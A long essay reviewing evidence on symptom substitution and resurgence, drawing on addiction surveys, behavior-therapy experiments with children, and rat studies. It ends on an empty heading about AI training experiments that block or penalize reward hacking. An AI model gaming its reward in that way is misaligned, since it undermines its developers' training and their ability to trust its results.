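Only two of the 96 studies concerned gambling, and their results differed. Kim, McGrath and Hodgins (2023), in *Addiction substitution and concurrent recovery in gambling disorder*, report that Toneatto and colleagues followed gamblers in treatment for a year and found that only four (5.1 percent) had started using a new substance during recovery. In the other study, younger adults who gambled less were drinking more and spending more time on the computer. The two results may be compatible, because someone who already drinks can drink more without taking up a new substance.

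Definitions matter even more when researchers include everyday behavior. For *Substitute Behaviors following Residential Substance Use Treatment in the Western Cape* (2021), Sinclair, Sussman and colleagues interviewed 137 people in South Africa during residential treatment and again, on average, about five and a half months later. They classified 36 percent as having substituted, 23 percent as having relapsed and 40 percent as abstinent. People counted as having substituted if they had given up their main drug, were doing something else more than before, and felt addicted to it. The questionnaire's 30 items included gambling, sex and eating too many sweets.

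With so many items, a high total is unsurprising. If each person had an independent 1.5 percent chance of meeting the definition on each item, about 36 percent of people would meet it on at least one. Sinclair and colleagues had no comparison group to show how often people take up such habits anyway. They also note that earlier estimates of substitution in treated patients range from 7 to 92 percent. The width of that range reflects differences in researchers' definitions more than differences among patients.

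### Switching drugs without recovering

The most common kind of replacement may have little to do with recovery. Shapira, Rosca and colleagues (2020), in *The switch from one substance-of-abuse to another*, interviewed 592 drug users in treatment in Israel. Three quarters (448) said they had used another illicit substance in place of their preferred one, but more than half of those 448 had done so fewer than five times in their lives.

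The researchers defined substitution as a deliberate choice based on factors such as each drug's price, availability, safety and legality. They excluded drugs that people took to strengthen or soften the effect of their usual one. Users who preferred heroin most often replaced it with methadone bought on the street (36 percent of reported switches), prescription opioids (18 percent) or cocaine (17 percent). Users who preferred cannabis most often switched to synthetic cannabinoids, which act on the same receptors but can be far more toxic, or to alcohol. About two thirds of all reported switches were to a drug of the same broad type.

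A man who buys methadone because his dealer has run out of heroin is still dependent on opioids, rather than newly addicted to something else. The behavioral account explains this easily, since the two drugs belong to one response class, and when one becomes scarce or expensive he uses more of the other. If he could get heroin again, he might well go back to it. The interviews provide no evidence that three quarters of these people would develop a new disorder if they recovered from their present one. The switch may matter more to health officials than the diagnosis, because a substitute drug can be deadlier than the original.

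A substitute can also be safer than the drug it replaces. Beaugard, Walley and Amodeo (2024), in *Everything is kind of the same except my mind is with me*, interviewed 14 people who had overcome an addiction to opioids or stimulants within the past year and had then increased their cannabis use. All said cannabis helped them stay away from their former drug. For some it weakened cravings, and nearly all used it to manage their moods. One man bought it after his evening shift, which had been one of his usual times for opioids, and found that the errand itself satisfied him.

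These people had replaced one drug with another that served some of the same purposes, and a psychoanalyst and a behavior therapist could both claim them as examples. But the participants chose the substitute for its lower risks, and reported better relationships and a better opinion of themselves. The study can't show how common such replacement is, because Beaugard and colleagues recruited only people who had increased their cannabis use.

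People who use two drugs are not necessarily replacing one with the other. Merrill's *Cohort of People With Non-Medical Opioid Use Did Not Substitute Cannabis* summarizes a study that compared individual days. Participants used both cannabis and opioids on 7 percent of days, only cannabis on 15 percent, only opioids on another 15 percent, and neither on 63 percent. After adjustment, the odds of opioid use were 1.86 times as high on days with cannabis use as on days without it. If participants had been using cannabis instead of opioids, the odds should have been lower on cannabis days. Comparing days would miss a slower change, however, such as someone giving up opioids in the spring and smoking cannabis every evening by the autumn.

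### Who replaces one addiction with another

If only a minority of people replace an addiction, it would help to know which ones. In their 2023 study, Kim and colleagues interviewed 185 people in Canada and the United States who had recovered from gambling disorder. They compared those who had developed problems with another substance or activity, those who had overcome another addiction within 12 months of overcoming gambling, and those who had done neither.

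The groups did not differ in their history of gambling. But the people who had substituted reported more childhood adversity, were more impulsive, had more trouble managing their emotions, and had worse ways of coping. When asked why they had taken up something else, they most often said they needed another way to cope.

Bandura and the analysts would both have expected substitution in people who cope badly, so the finding doesn't favor either side.

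The study also defined substitutes broadly. It counted an old addiction that resurfaced during recovery. For activities such as exercise, shopping or video games, a person needed only one of five signs of addiction. One sign was using the activity more often than not to improve a bad mood, which is also why many people who have never gambled go running.

Clinicians still worry about substitution. *Substance Use Treatment Professionals' Views on Addressing Substitute Addictions* (2026) describes it as a central concern in treatment-assisted recovery. Clinicians may well be right about the patients they see, since people who quit drinking and then develop a problem with sedatives are more likely to return to the clinic than those who quit and stay well.

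## Experiments that measured several behaviors in one person

The addiction surveys could not separate the effects of quitting from the differences between people who quit and people who don't. Behavior therapists can avoid that problem by comparing a person with himself. In a reversal design, an observer counts a behavior over several sessions without treatment and then over several sessions with it. The therapist then withdraws the treatment and later resumes it. If a boy hits often in both phases without treatment and rarely in both phases with it, the treatment is probably responsible. A head cold or a new classmate might also change how often he hits, but is unlikely to do so each time the treatment starts or stops.

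To study response covariation, the observer also counts behaviors that the therapist does not treat. Suppose the boy bites more whenever the therapist treats his hitting, and less whenever the treatment stops. This pattern would come close to distinguishing a substitute from a coincidence, which Bandura doubted anyone could do in an individual client. But the method can only detect behaviors that respond within days. An eating disorder that took a year to develop would not vanish because the therapist stopped treating the hitting for a week.

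An observer who counts many behaviors will also find some that seem to follow the treatment by chance. Suppose a behavior is unrelated to the treatment and its average varies at random across the four phases. The four averages can fall in 24 orders, and 10 of these alternate, either up-down-up or down-up-down, so about four of ten unrelated behaviors would seem to respond. Researchers guard against this by checking session by session for a clear gap between phases and by adding phases. Naming in advance which behavior should change, and in which direction, also helps.

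Even a convincing reversal shows only that the treatment changed both behaviors, not that the change in one caused the change in the other. If a teacher praises a boy for keeping his hands to himself, the extra attention may give him less reason to bite, whether or not he hits less.

### Early reports of side effects

In 1972 Sajwaj, Twardosz and Burke worked with a boy in a remedial preschool who talked to his teacher excessively. The teacher ignored his conversation during free play, and the researchers recorded what else changed. The boy talked more to his classmates, the result McDowell explained with Herrnstein's equation, and played with them more cooperatively. But in another setting he did less of what he was supposed to do and became more disruptive. An observer could have reported either a spread of good effects or substitution, depending on which setting he observed.

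According to Heinicke, the researchers guessed that by ignoring one behavior, the teacher had changed how people responded to the boy's other behaviors. For example, classmates who now played with him might also laugh when he misbehaved. The guess is plausible, but it doesn't predict which behaviors will improve and which will get worse. In 1974 Willems concluded from such findings that anyone treating one problem behavior should also monitor the person's other problem behaviors.

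Twardosz and Sajwaj had a better result in the same preschool research. They prompted and rewarded a hyperactive boy for sitting. He sat more, spent less time in odd postures, used toys more and stayed closer to other children, while his normal walking did not change. Since sitting takes time, he had to do less of something else, but that could have been walking or playing instead of posturing. So the time a new behavior takes doesn't determine which old behavior it displaces.

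In 1975, Robert Wahler recorded many behaviors of two troubled boys, at home and at school, before and during treatment. Each boy had clusters of behaviors that rose and fell in a stable pattern, but his clusters at home differed from those at school. This difference between settings, like the nagging that continues only at the grandmother's house, fits the behavioral account better than the psychoanalytic one.

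However, a cluster is only a correlation. Two behaviors may increase together because they lead to the same consequence, because the same event triggers both, or because one provides the opportunity for the other. For example, a boy may both argue and chew his pencil when he has arithmetic to do. A therapist who knows only that the two go together can't predict how the chewing will change if his parents get him to stop arguing.

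### Raising compliance

*Compliance training and behavioral covariation in the treatment of multiple behavior problems* (Russo, Cataldo and Cushing, 1981) describes an experiment in which adults trained three children to follow instructions. They gave the children clear instructions, praised them for following through, and gently guided them when they stalled. The children also cried, attacked people and injured themselves. The training did not target these problems, but they declined as compliance rose.

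*Treating Preschool Children with Multiple Behavior Problems* (1991) reports covariation and side effects in four children aged three to five, who received treatment in a classroom for 45 minutes a day. The children disobeyed, did not pay attention and did poorly at their schoolwork. One would expect these three problems to change together, since a child who ignores the teacher will also miss the lesson.

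In 1986, Parrish, Cataldo and colleagues tested the relationship between compliance and problem behavior in four children with developmental disabilities. Over five conditions, they raised and lowered first one behavior and then the other. Problem behavior fell when they increased compliance, and compliance rose when they reduced problem behavior. The untreated behavior moved in the opposite direction whatever method they used.

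This is stronger evidence than the 1981 result. If the children had behaved better only because adults praised them for obeying, there would have been no obvious reason for compliance to rise when the researchers treated problem behavior instead, so the two behaviors seem to be connected.

Part of the connection may be arithmetic, though. Suppose a therapist gives a child 20 instructions, and the child obeys 6, responds to 10 by hitting, and ignores 4. If training gets him to obey 18, he can respond to at most 2 by hitting, so unless he also hits while obeying, the hitting has to fall, whatever was causing it. Compliance is still useful to teach, but teaching it is a poor test of substitution. A new problem would be easier to see when nobody is giving the child instructions, such as at lunch or during free play.

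Slocum and Vollmer (2015) describe compliance as a built-in competing behavior when a person misbehaves to escape demands. Escape and other forms of relief maintain about a third of problem behavior in people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, according to *Accumulated and Distributed Response-Reinforcer Arrangements during the Treatment of Escape-Maintained Problem Behavior*. The usual way to extinguish the behavior is to continue with the demand, which may mean physically guiding the person through the task. Slocum and Vollmer point out that this can be dangerous or impossible with someone larger than the therapist. If rewarding compliance reduces the misbehavior, therapists may be able to avoid having to use physical guidance.

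### How a functional analysis finds the shared consequence

To predict which behavior will replace another, a therapist needs to know what the person gets from each one. In a functional analysis, the therapist changes what happens before and after a behavior to see which conditions make it frequent. This is a small experiment, often with sessions of only a few minutes, and it includes a control condition in which the person already has what the behavior might get them.

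*Cortisol as a Biomarker for Stress During the Assessment and Treatment* calls functional analysis the "gold standard" for finding the reasons for destructive behavior. It describes the preparations for two participants, Horace and Boris. Each had an iPad for a minute before a test session. Horace's session room contained teaching materials, while Boris's resembled his bedroom when it was messy, with toys on the floor, laundry to fold and paper to recycle.

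The table gives typical test conditions. The last column contains invented examples of what a therapist might then expect.

| What the therapist arranges | What frequent problem behavior suggests | What may increase if the therapist only blocks that behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the child, but responds to problem behavior | It earns attention | Interrupting, clinging |
| Gives the child tasks, but allows a break after problem behavior | It earns escape | Tearing up worksheets, complaining of a stomachache |
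| Takes away a favorite toy, but returns it after problem behavior | It earns the toy | Begging, grabbing |
| Leaves the child alone with nothing to do | The behavior is rewarding in itself | Other behavior that feels similar |

If a therapist both stops the chores and returns the iPad after a child's outburst, she may learn that the combination encourages outbursts without learning which part matters. That could be enough to design a treatment that provides both. It would be less useful for predicting what behavior might replace the outbursts, because a child who wants the iPad will try different things from a child who wants to avoid chores.

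Vollmer and colleagues explain that if the result shows that attention reinforces a child's self-injury, the therapist should withhold attention after self-injury and give it for an acceptable alternative. To also predict side effects, the therapist would analyze every problem behavior and group those with the same reinforcer. Blocking one behavior should then put the others in its group at risk of increasing, but not those in other groups.

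A functional analysis also requires the therapist to identify the benefit of a behavior before any substitute appears. If she finds that hitting and screaming both lead to a break from work but rocking doesn't, an increase in rocking when she blocks the hitting would be evidence against her explanation.

Few therapists do all this. Heinicke notes that running several functional analyses takes a long time, and that delaying treatment may be unsafe while someone is seriously injuring himself or others. The analysis can also fail. In *Within-Session Patterns of Responding during Functional Analyses*, Roane, Lerman and colleagues deal with cases where problem behavior is about equally frequent in every test condition. The behavior could be reinforced by several consequences, or it could depend on none of those tested. Minute-by-minute counts sometimes show which explanation is right, since a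 child who wants attention should engage in less of the behavior once he has it.

### Treating one response or the whole class

Sprague and Horner came closest to a direct test in 1992. They worked with two adolescents who had severe intellectual disabilities and several problem behaviors each, and compared treating a single behavior with treating all the behaviors in its response class.

The treatments for single behaviors were reprimands and blocking, in which someone physically prevents the response. According to Heinicke, one or more of the other problem behaviors increased when the researchers used these treatments. To treat the whole class of behaviors, the researchers rewarded an acceptable alternative or helped the student with the task in advance. All of the problem behaviors then decreased.

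A hypothetical student who hits, screams and shakes his head when he can't do a task shows why the treatments might differ. If a teacher catches his arm each time he tries to hit, the task is as hard as before, and screaming may still bring somebody to help him or put the task away. If the teacher helps him at the start, he has less reason to hit or scream. If she teaches him to signal for help, the task stays hard, but he has an easier way to deal with it. She doesn't have to know every problem behavior he might use, including those she has never seen.

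Reprimands are meant to punish, but they also supply attention. McDowell's 11-year-old patient, for example, scratched himself because his family reprimanded him for it. If a student hits to escape work, a reprimand may suppress the hitting for a while, but screaming might still get him out of the work. If he hits for attention, the reprimand may strengthen the hitting.

An analyst could also have predicted the increase under blocking. But help with a worksheet does not resolve an unconscious conflict, so on the psychoanalytic account it should not have reduced the whole set of problem behaviors. The reduction therefore supports the behavioral explanation of these behaviors over the psychoanalytic one. An analyst could reply that these adolescents did not have neurotic symptoms in Freud's sense. That seems fair, so the experiment does not refute Freud's explanation of phobias.

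Sprague and Horner's students each showed an increase in other problem behavior under one treatment and a decrease under another. The outcome therefore depended on what the therapist did, even if some people are prone to substitution, as the study of recovered gamblers might suggest.

The behavior that increases can also be worse than the one it replaces, as Shukla and Albin reported in 1996. An adolescent boy with severe to profound disabilities got out of tasks through fairly mild behaviors, such as pushing the materials away, and dangerous ones, such as hitting himself or kicking people. When the researchers stopped giving him a break for the mild behaviors but still gave one for the dangerous ones, he used the dangerous ones more often.

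Analysts had warned for years that a substitute might be worse than the original symptom. This boy is a clear example, but the treatment plan caused the substitution by, in effect, requiring him to kick someone to get a rest. The researchers did this on purpose, to see what would happen. A teacher could do it by accident if she stopped giving in to minor defiance but still ended the lesson when the boy became violent.

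Heinicke observes that therapists usually treat the most severe behavior first and often don't monitor the milder ones. Treating the most severe behavior first may be safer. If kicking stops working while pushing the worksheet away still works, a shift from one to the other is also substitution, but the boy's teacher would welcome it.

### Behaviors that appear in a fixed order

The order in which a person tries things can also reveal a response class. *Identification and Modification of a Response Class Hierarchy* (Lalli, Mace and colleagues, 1995) describes a person who tended to scream, then attack people, then injure herself when a therapist made demands. The therapist granted a break only after one chosen behavior, and the researchers measured how long each behavior took to appear. The behaviors appeared in a predictable order. The researchers also added a spoken response to the class,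 and it worked the same way as the problem behaviors.

The finding complicates a policy of standing firm. If an adult refuses a break for screaming but gives one once hitting starts, screaming becomes a step toward hitting. An adult who responds to the first sign of distress may prevent the violence, but she also rewards the screaming. A spoken request for a break avoids both problems if it comes early enough in the sequence.

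In *Analysis of response class hierarchies with attention-maintained problem behaviors*, Harding, Wacker and colleagues found a similar order in two people whose problem behavior earned attention instead of escape. Ordinary functional analyses had been inconclusive. When the researchers extinguished the forms of problem behavior separately, mild behaviors nearly always came before severe ones. This may help explain how an analysis can miss the cause of severe behavior. If whining already gets a response, the person has no need to escalate, and the therapist records no severe behavior in any condition.

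Therapists can use the order in which behaviors occur to avoid provoking a dangerous one. *Functional Analysis Decision-Making Considerations* describes a precursor analysis, in which the therapist reinforces a milder behavior that reliably comes first and tests what maintains it, instead of testing the dangerous behavior. The method works only if the two behaviors belong to the same response class.

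Fritz and colleagues (2013) checked this assumption. Using videos and a checklist, they found at least one precursor for each of 16 people with problem behavior. For eight people, they ran separate functional analyses of the precursor and the severe behavior, and the two analyses agreed in seven cases. With so few people, the true rate of agreement could be from about 47 percent to nearly 100 percent. They then treated the precursors of two people by giving reinforcement on a schedule, gradually reducing it, and reinforcing an appropriate alternative. The precursors decreased, and severe behavior stayed low.

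Treating the mild behavior had opposite effects in the two experiments. Shukla and Albin only stopped rewarding the mild behavior, and worse behavior could still earn the reward. Fritz and colleagues supplied the reward in other ways, so participants needed neither the mild nor the severe behavior to get it.

One behavior can also reliably precede another because it is a step toward it. A child has to pick up a toy before he can throw it, so a therapist who prevents him from picking it up also prevents the throwing. But if the child shouts and then throws things because shouting has failed, ignoring the shouting should increase the throwing. An observer might record the same kind of sequence in both cases, so the therapist has to intervene to find out which it is.

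### Teaching a request

In *Reducing behavior problems through functional communication training*, Carr and Durand (1985) tried to give children a better way to get what they had been getting through problem behavior. They first looked for the situations in which four children with developmental disabilities had tantrums, attacked people or injured themselves. Depending on the child, these behaviors were more likely when adults gave little attention, when the work was difficult, or both.

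They then taught each child to ask for the attention or help that was missing. A child who wanted attention could ask, "Am I doing good work?" A child who was stuck could say, "I don't understand," and the teacher would help. Problem behavior fell in all four children.

As a control, the researchers also taught the children a request that did not match the purpose of their problem behavior. For example, a child who needed help learned to ask for praise. This did not solve the behavior problem. Learning to speak politely, practicing a new skill and receiving an adult's response were therefore not enough by themselves, and the request also had to serve the same purpose as the problem behavior.

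Carr and Durand treated problem behavior as a kind of nonverbal communication that could serve the same function as a spoken request. Strengthening the request should then weaken the problem behavior. Communication in this sense need not be intentional. The explanation requires only that a child's head-banging, for example, has brought him help in the past.

Carr and Durand's result is the reverse of harmful substitution. A therapist deliberately uses the response class to replace one behavior with another that people can live with. Carr and Durand chose the substitute before treatment began.

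Teaching the request may not be enough if the old behavior is still reinforced. In *The Effects of Competing Reinforcement Schedules on the Acquisition of Functional Communication*, Kelley, Lerman and Van Camp (2002) trained three people while their problem behavior was still sometimes reinforced. For two of the three, the training worked best when the therapists also stopped reinforcing the problem behavior or blocked it. This agrees with Herrnstein's equation, in which problem behavior that is still reinforced decreases but does not disappear.

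Blocking seems to have helped in Kelley's study and done harm in Sprague and Horner's. The difference is probably that Kelley's participants had learned a request that worked. If other people stop answering that request, as a new teacher might, the old behavior may return, an effect called resurgence.

### Small samples, short observation and missing results

The experiments by Sajwaj, Wahler, Russo, Parrish, Sprague, Lalli, Carr and their co-workers included fewer than 20 participants in total. That is enough to show that treating one behavior can change another, and in some cases how, but not how often this happens. The randomized trials, by contrast, reported averages, which could easily have hidden a substitute symptom in one patient out of ten. A reversal experiment with that patient might have detected it, but the researchers would have had to know which patient to choose.

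The participants were also unusual in that most were children or adolescents with developmental disabilities, and adults controlled many of the consequences of their behavior. A teacher, for example, can decide whether hitting ends a lesson. The same principles may apply to an adult who feels relieved when he avoids an elevator, but that would be hard to demonstrate in an experiment because a therapist can't remove the relief to see what he does instead.

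The experiments mostly covered behavior that an observer could count in short sessions. A worry that a child kept to himself would not appear in the records, and neither, usually, would a problem that developed six months later. The experiments could also overstate substitution. When a familiar behavior stops working, a child may try several others for a day or two and drop them when they also fail. If the phase ends on the second day, the researchers will report an increase that might have disappeared by the end of the week.

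Observers can also overlook a substitute behavior that happens in front of them. Heinicke gives the example of a 2006 study in which Baker, Hanley and Mathews treated an elderly woman with dementia who attacked her caregivers. They gave her regular breaks from caregiving tasks whether or not she was aggressive, and her severe aggression fell almost to zero. But she may have had other ways to escape the tasks, such as false complaints of illness. Nobody measured these, so the study doesn't show whether they changed along with her aggression. They might have increased, but they might equally have decreased, since she was already getting breaks.

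Clear results are probably also overrepresented in print. *Evaluating the quality of systematic reviews and meta-analyses published in behaviour analysis* (2026) describes three ways this can happen. Researchers may adjust a treatment until it works and not report the earlier failures. They may choose not to submit a study that found no effect. Or they may publish a study but leave out the participants or phases with the weakest effects.

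Some evidence suggests that the second problem is not always serious. *Self‐management interventions for reducing challenging behaviors among school‐age students* included both unpublished dissertations and journal articles, and found no significant difference between their effect sizes. The comparison is a poor check on the first problem, because doctoral students can also adjust a treatment until it works. Self-management programs also differ from experiments on covariation.

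Selective publication could bias the evidence on symptom substitution in either direction. Researchers who want to show that a treatment works have little reason to emphasize a behavior that got worse, and may never measure it. Researchers who study response covariation need behaviors that change together, so they have more reason to publish a case in which blocking one behavior increased another than one in which the second behavior stayed the same. The published experiments are therefore better evidence of the conditions under which replacement occurs than of how common it is.

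## Laboratory experiments on blocked, extinguished and punished responses

In 1948, Neal Miller created a fear in rats and then decided which actions would relieve it. Bandura cited this experiment to show how one fearful habit replaces another.

Miller used a box with a white compartment and a black one, joined by a door. In Bandura's account, Miller first shocked the rats in the white compartment until they learned to run through the open door into the black one. He then stopped the shocks, and the rats kept running. Next he shut the door so that it opened only if a rat turned a small wheel. Coons (2014), one of Miller's students, adds in the memoir *Neal E. Miller* that the rats defecated and showed other signs of fear. They found the wheel by trial and error and quickly learned to turn it. Finally, Miller disconnected the wheel and made a bar open the door instead. The rats soon stopped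 turning the wheel and pressed the bar.

Running, turning a wheel and pressing a bar are different actions, but each got the rats out of the white compartment. Since the shocks had stopped, relief from fear was the only obvious reward. This makes the experiment the clearest laboratory case of one response replacing another while a common cause persists. Miller knew the cause because he had produced it himself, while a therapist has to infer the cause of a patient's symptoms.

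An analyst could point out that the fear remained when Miller blocked its first two outlets, and that the rats then found a third. A behavior therapist could answer that the three responses formed a response class and that the rats used whichever one worked. Miller might have accepted both descriptions, since he spent years restating Freud's theory in terms of learning. He had also gone to Vienna for a training analysis with Heinz Hartmann, a trip Coons traces to Miller's idea that repression resembled what Pavlov called inhibition.

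But a rat's fear is unlike a repressed wish, which according to Freud keeps its energy for years. Rats eventually stop escaping if the shocks don't return. In *Fear conditioning and extinction as a function of escape*, rats that had learned to escape from white to black took nearly twice as many trials to stop as rats that had learned the reverse, but both groups stopped. (The difference suggests that rats dislike white compartments to begin with, so Miller may not have created all of the fear.)

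Miller also chose the replacement response. The rats began pressing the bar because he had connected it to the door, and the experiment doesn't show what they would have done if nothing had opened the door.

Miller's rats might simply have frozen. Crawford, Masterson and Wilson (1977), in *Species-specific defense reactions in escape-from-fear situations*, had great trouble getting rats to learn even one new escape response. They paired a signal with shock 35 times, then let the rats end the signal by jumping a low hurdle into a safe box. In four experiments with 90 rats, including controls, most animals stayed still or responded erratically. Results improved only in a fifth experiment, when the researchers punished some rats for staying still during a single trial. They concluded that fear triggers an inborn choice between freezing and fleeing. Miller's rats had already practiced running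 from the shock, which may have made them more likely to flee. A patient who loses his usual escape might likewise do nothing, and a clinician counting new symptoms could easily overlook that.

### When an older response comes back

Miller's rats had to discover each replacement response, but animals and people often already know one. O. H. Mowrer studied such a case in 1940. According to *Efeitos da punição de uma resposta alternativa na ressurgência* (Azevedo, 2018), Mowrer's rats first learned to avoid shocks by staying in a certain position, and later by pressing a pedal. When he electrified the pedal, they went back to the position. He presented this as an analogue of regression, Freud's term for a return to earlier forms of satisfaction.

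Psychologists now study such returns mainly as resurgence, in which an earlier behavior comes back when the behavior that replaced it stops being reinforced. The usual experiment has three phases, as in one that Leitenberg, Rawson and Bath published in 1970. Rats first earned food by pressing a lever. Then only a second lever produced food, so the rats switched to it. In the third phase neither lever produced food, and the rats went back to pressing the first, although it had produced no food since the first phase.

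Resurgence is a kind of relapse, but an observer who never saw the old behavior, such as a child's new teacher, can mistake it for symptom substitution.

An animal's earlier learning also affects the form of the behavior that returns. *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats* describes an experiment by Diaz and colleagues with a row of seven levers. Rats earned food by pressing the middle lever, and they pressed the other levers less often the farther these were from it. They then learned to pull a chain for food instead. When the chain stopped producing food, the rats pressed the levers again in much the same pattern as before.

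Not every replacement is a previously extinguished response. In *Emergence of complex dynamics of choice due to repeated exposures*, animals tried other choices the first time their usual choice stopped working, before the experimenters had extinguished anything else, so those choices can't have been resurgence.

### Resurgence as Choice

In 2017 Shahan and Craig proposed a theory of resurgence related to Herrnstein's equation. The theory, Resurgence as Choice, treats the old response (the target) and its replacement (the alternative) as two options that compete:

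probability of choosing the target = *V*<sub>T</sub> ÷ (*V*<sub>T</sub> + *V*<sub>A</sub>)

Here *V*<sub>T</sub> and *V*<sub>A</sub> are the values of the target and the alternative. Azevedo explains that each value is a weighted sum of the reward rates in past sessions. Recent sessions have more weight, but old ones continue to count for a long time.

An animal that has gone unrewarded for weeks may do very little of either. The theory therefore adds a term for arousal, *A*, which is proportional to the total value of the two options. Leaving out a correction for any built-in preference between them, the equation is:

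rate of the target = *k* × *V*<sub>T</sub> ÷ (*V*<sub>T</sub> + *V*<sub>A</sub> + 1/*A*), where *A* = *a* × (*V*<sub>T</sub> + *V*<sub>A</sub>)

The constant *k* is the highest rate the target can reach, and *a* determines how strongly value affects arousal. As more time passes since the rewards, 1/*A* grows and both responses become less frequent.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rat has ten sessions with one lever and then ten with another, and earns ten rewards in each session. Let a session's weight be proportional to 1 divided by the square of its age, so that the latest session counts four times as much as the one before it, and let all the weights add up to 1. With *k* at 100 and *a* at 1, the equation gives these results after the second lever stops producing food:

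| Sessions without food | Value of first lever | Value of second lever | First lever's share | Presses on first lever | Presses on second lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 9.71 | 3% | 2.9 | 96.1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 3.49 | 7% | 6.3 | 87.0 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 18% | 7.8 | 36.1 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 34% | 0.7 | 1.4 |

The first lever loses value throughout. The rat presses it more for a while only because the second lever, whose value depends on recent rewards, loses value faster. Later the rat nearly stops pressing either lever. This fits *The Effects of Quality of Reinforcement on the Resurgence of Responding* (2025), which describes resurgence as often temporary.

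If the theory is right, the old behavior can return even while the alternative still earns some reward. In *Resurgence and alternative reinforcer magnitude* (2017), cutting the reward from six food pellets to one produced as much resurgence as cutting it to none, though cutting it to three produced no resurgence. Azevedo's review also found that richer rewards for the alternative tend to lead to more resurgence when they end. A treatment that rewards the alternative very generously may therefore lead to more resurgence in patients when the rewards stop.

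The theory may fit the evidence on length of treatment less well. In the invented example, extending training with the second lever from ten sessions to 30 would reduce the first lever's share after five sessions without food from 18 percent to 4 percent. But Azevedo cites three studies in which longer training with the alternative made no difference to resurgence, and only one with a different result. The full theory's rule for the weights is more flexible than the example's, which may reduce the discrepancy.

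### Punishing the replacement

If resurgence depends on a loss of value, punishing the alternative should also cause it, even when the alternative is still rewarded. Fontes, Todorov and Shahan (2018) tested this with rats in *Punishment of an alternative behavior generates resurgence*. Six rats first earned food by pressing a lever. After the lever stopped working, they earned it by poking their noses into a hole in the opposite wall. In the third phase, the hole still produced food, but each poke also had a 50% chance of producing a foot shock. The researchers raised the current from 0.25 to 0.75 milliamperes over several sessions.

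All six rats pressed the lever more. The researchers repeated the whole sequence twice, with the same result each time, although equipment trouble reduced the last round to five rats. Lever pressing returned mostly at the stronger shocks in the first round but tended to return at the weakest in later rounds.

Bandura expected a punished teenager to turn to other offenses that were rewarded, but these rats turned to a lever that no longer produced anything, even though food was still available at the hole. Evidently, a behavior can temporarily replace another because it was rewarded in the past, and a therapist looking for its current reward would not find one.

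The rats poked less once the shocks began, so they also got less food, which alone could cause resurgence. Azevedo doubts that this explains the result. In the second round, average food deliveries fell from 3.48 to 2.26 a minute in the first session with shocks. In the third, they fell only from 3.38 to 2.61, yet two rats showed more resurgence than in the second round, and two showed less. A stronger test would have included rats that lost the same amount of food without shocks. Some rats also pressed slightly more often on a lever that had never produced food, so part of the resurgence may have been agitation.

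Other punishments brought back the old response less reliably. When Azevedo used shocks of 0.6 milliamperes from the start, nose-poking immediately fell almost to zero, and only three of six rats returned to the lever. The other three pressed it less than before. Strong punishment may have suppressed the old response along with the new one. In a third experiment, she replaced the shocks with periods when the rats could not earn a reward, and lengthened these from 5 to 50 seconds. Only one of six rats showed resurgence.

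Azevedo also describes a 1996 experiment on people by Wilson and Hayes. Participants learned one way of matching items, then a second. When the word "WRONG" began to appear after they used the second way, 18 of 23 went back to the first. But the researchers had also stopped rewarding the second way, so the return to the first may have been ordinary resurgence.

An animal may also revert to an old habit without being punished for the new one. In 1933 Hamilton and Krechevsky taught rats one choice in a maze and then another. When the rats were later shocked before choosing, 11 of 18 reverted to the choice they had learned first. The return of an old symptom during a stressful period may therefore be weak evidence about whether treatment blocked anything.

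### Other problem behavior in children

Sullivan and colleagues (2020) studied three autistic children who each had several forms of problem behavior. According to the abstract in Behaviorist Book Club's *Measurement of nontargeted problem behavior during investigations of resurgence*, the researchers took one form through the three phases of a resurgence experiment and also measured forms they had not targeted. The targeted form returned in all three children, and untargeted forms emerged with it. The same thing happened when the researchers shortened the procedure to 30 minutes.

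These other forms probably belonged to the same response class. If so, several older responses can increase when one stops working. However, extinction can provoke aggression by itself, so some of the untargeted behavior may have been a reaction to frustration rather than another attempt to get the reward.

Resurgence is a practical problem for therapists who teach children to replace problem behavior with a request, as Carr and Durand did. Children may ask very often or at inconvenient times, and parents can't grant every request. *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules* reports resurgence in 19 of 25 cases (76 percent) when therapists began granting requests less often. Even a brief return of destructive behavior can injure the child or a caregiver.

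Researchers are therefore looking for ways to prepare people for unanswered requests. Earlier studies found that resurgence is weaker if sessions in which the alternative response is rewarded alternate with equally long sessions in which it isn't. Since a therapist would rather not ignore a child for half of the treatment, Shahan, Hiltz and colleagues (2025), in *Contingency discrimination training and resurgence*, used rats to test unrewarded sessions as short as five minutes for every 30 minutes with rewards.

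Teaching several requests may also help keep the original behavior from returning. In one pair of participants in *The Impact of Teaching Multiple Responses on Resurgence of Target Behavior* (2025), one person learned three requests and the other learned one. Neither returned to the original behavior when all the requests stopped working, so this pair provides no evidence that three requests are better than one.

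Resurgence may depend on cues as well as on the value of the reward. Trask, Keim and Bouton tested this with rats in a 2018 study, whose abstract Behaviorist Book Club also reproduces. In some sessions the rats' first response earned nothing while the second earned one kind of reward. In others the first response was unavailable and the second earned a different kind. Later, free deliveries of the reward from the first type of session weakened resurgence, but free deliveries of the other reward did not. The effective reward may have reminded the rats that the first response no longer worked, because it had been present while that response was failing.

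Trask and colleagues concluded that their results did not fit Resurgence as Choice. They fit a rival theory better, in which animals learn that a response fails in a particular context, which includes the available rewards. Azevedo objects that this theory defines context too loosely. If resurgence doesn't occur, the theory's supporters can always say that the context did not change enough.

### Resurgence and fast relearning

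An old behavior may also return because it works again. This relearning can be much faster than the original learning. In the rats that went through Azevedo's sequence three times, lever pressing returned more quickly each time she restored the food than it had developed at first, despite the extinction and shocks in between. This differs from resurgence, in which the rats pressed the lever even though it produced no food.

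An extinguished response can also return after a break from the conditions of extinction, which is called spontaneous recovery. Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026), in *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*, distinguish this from resurgence. They studied the two together in people because they could easily coincide, as when a patient comes back from a holiday to find that his new behavior no longer works either.

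Suppose a boy who has learned to ask politely starts screaming again. If his mother gave in to a scream last week, he may be relearning to scream, and she needs to stop giving in. If she has been too busy to answer his requests, the screaming may be resurgence, and she should answer them. Resurgence should fade if screaming still gets him nothing, but relearned screaming will continue for as long as it works. If she gives in to a scream that began as resurgence, he will start to relearn it, so she may not have long to tell the two apart.

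## AI training experiments that block or penalize a reward hack

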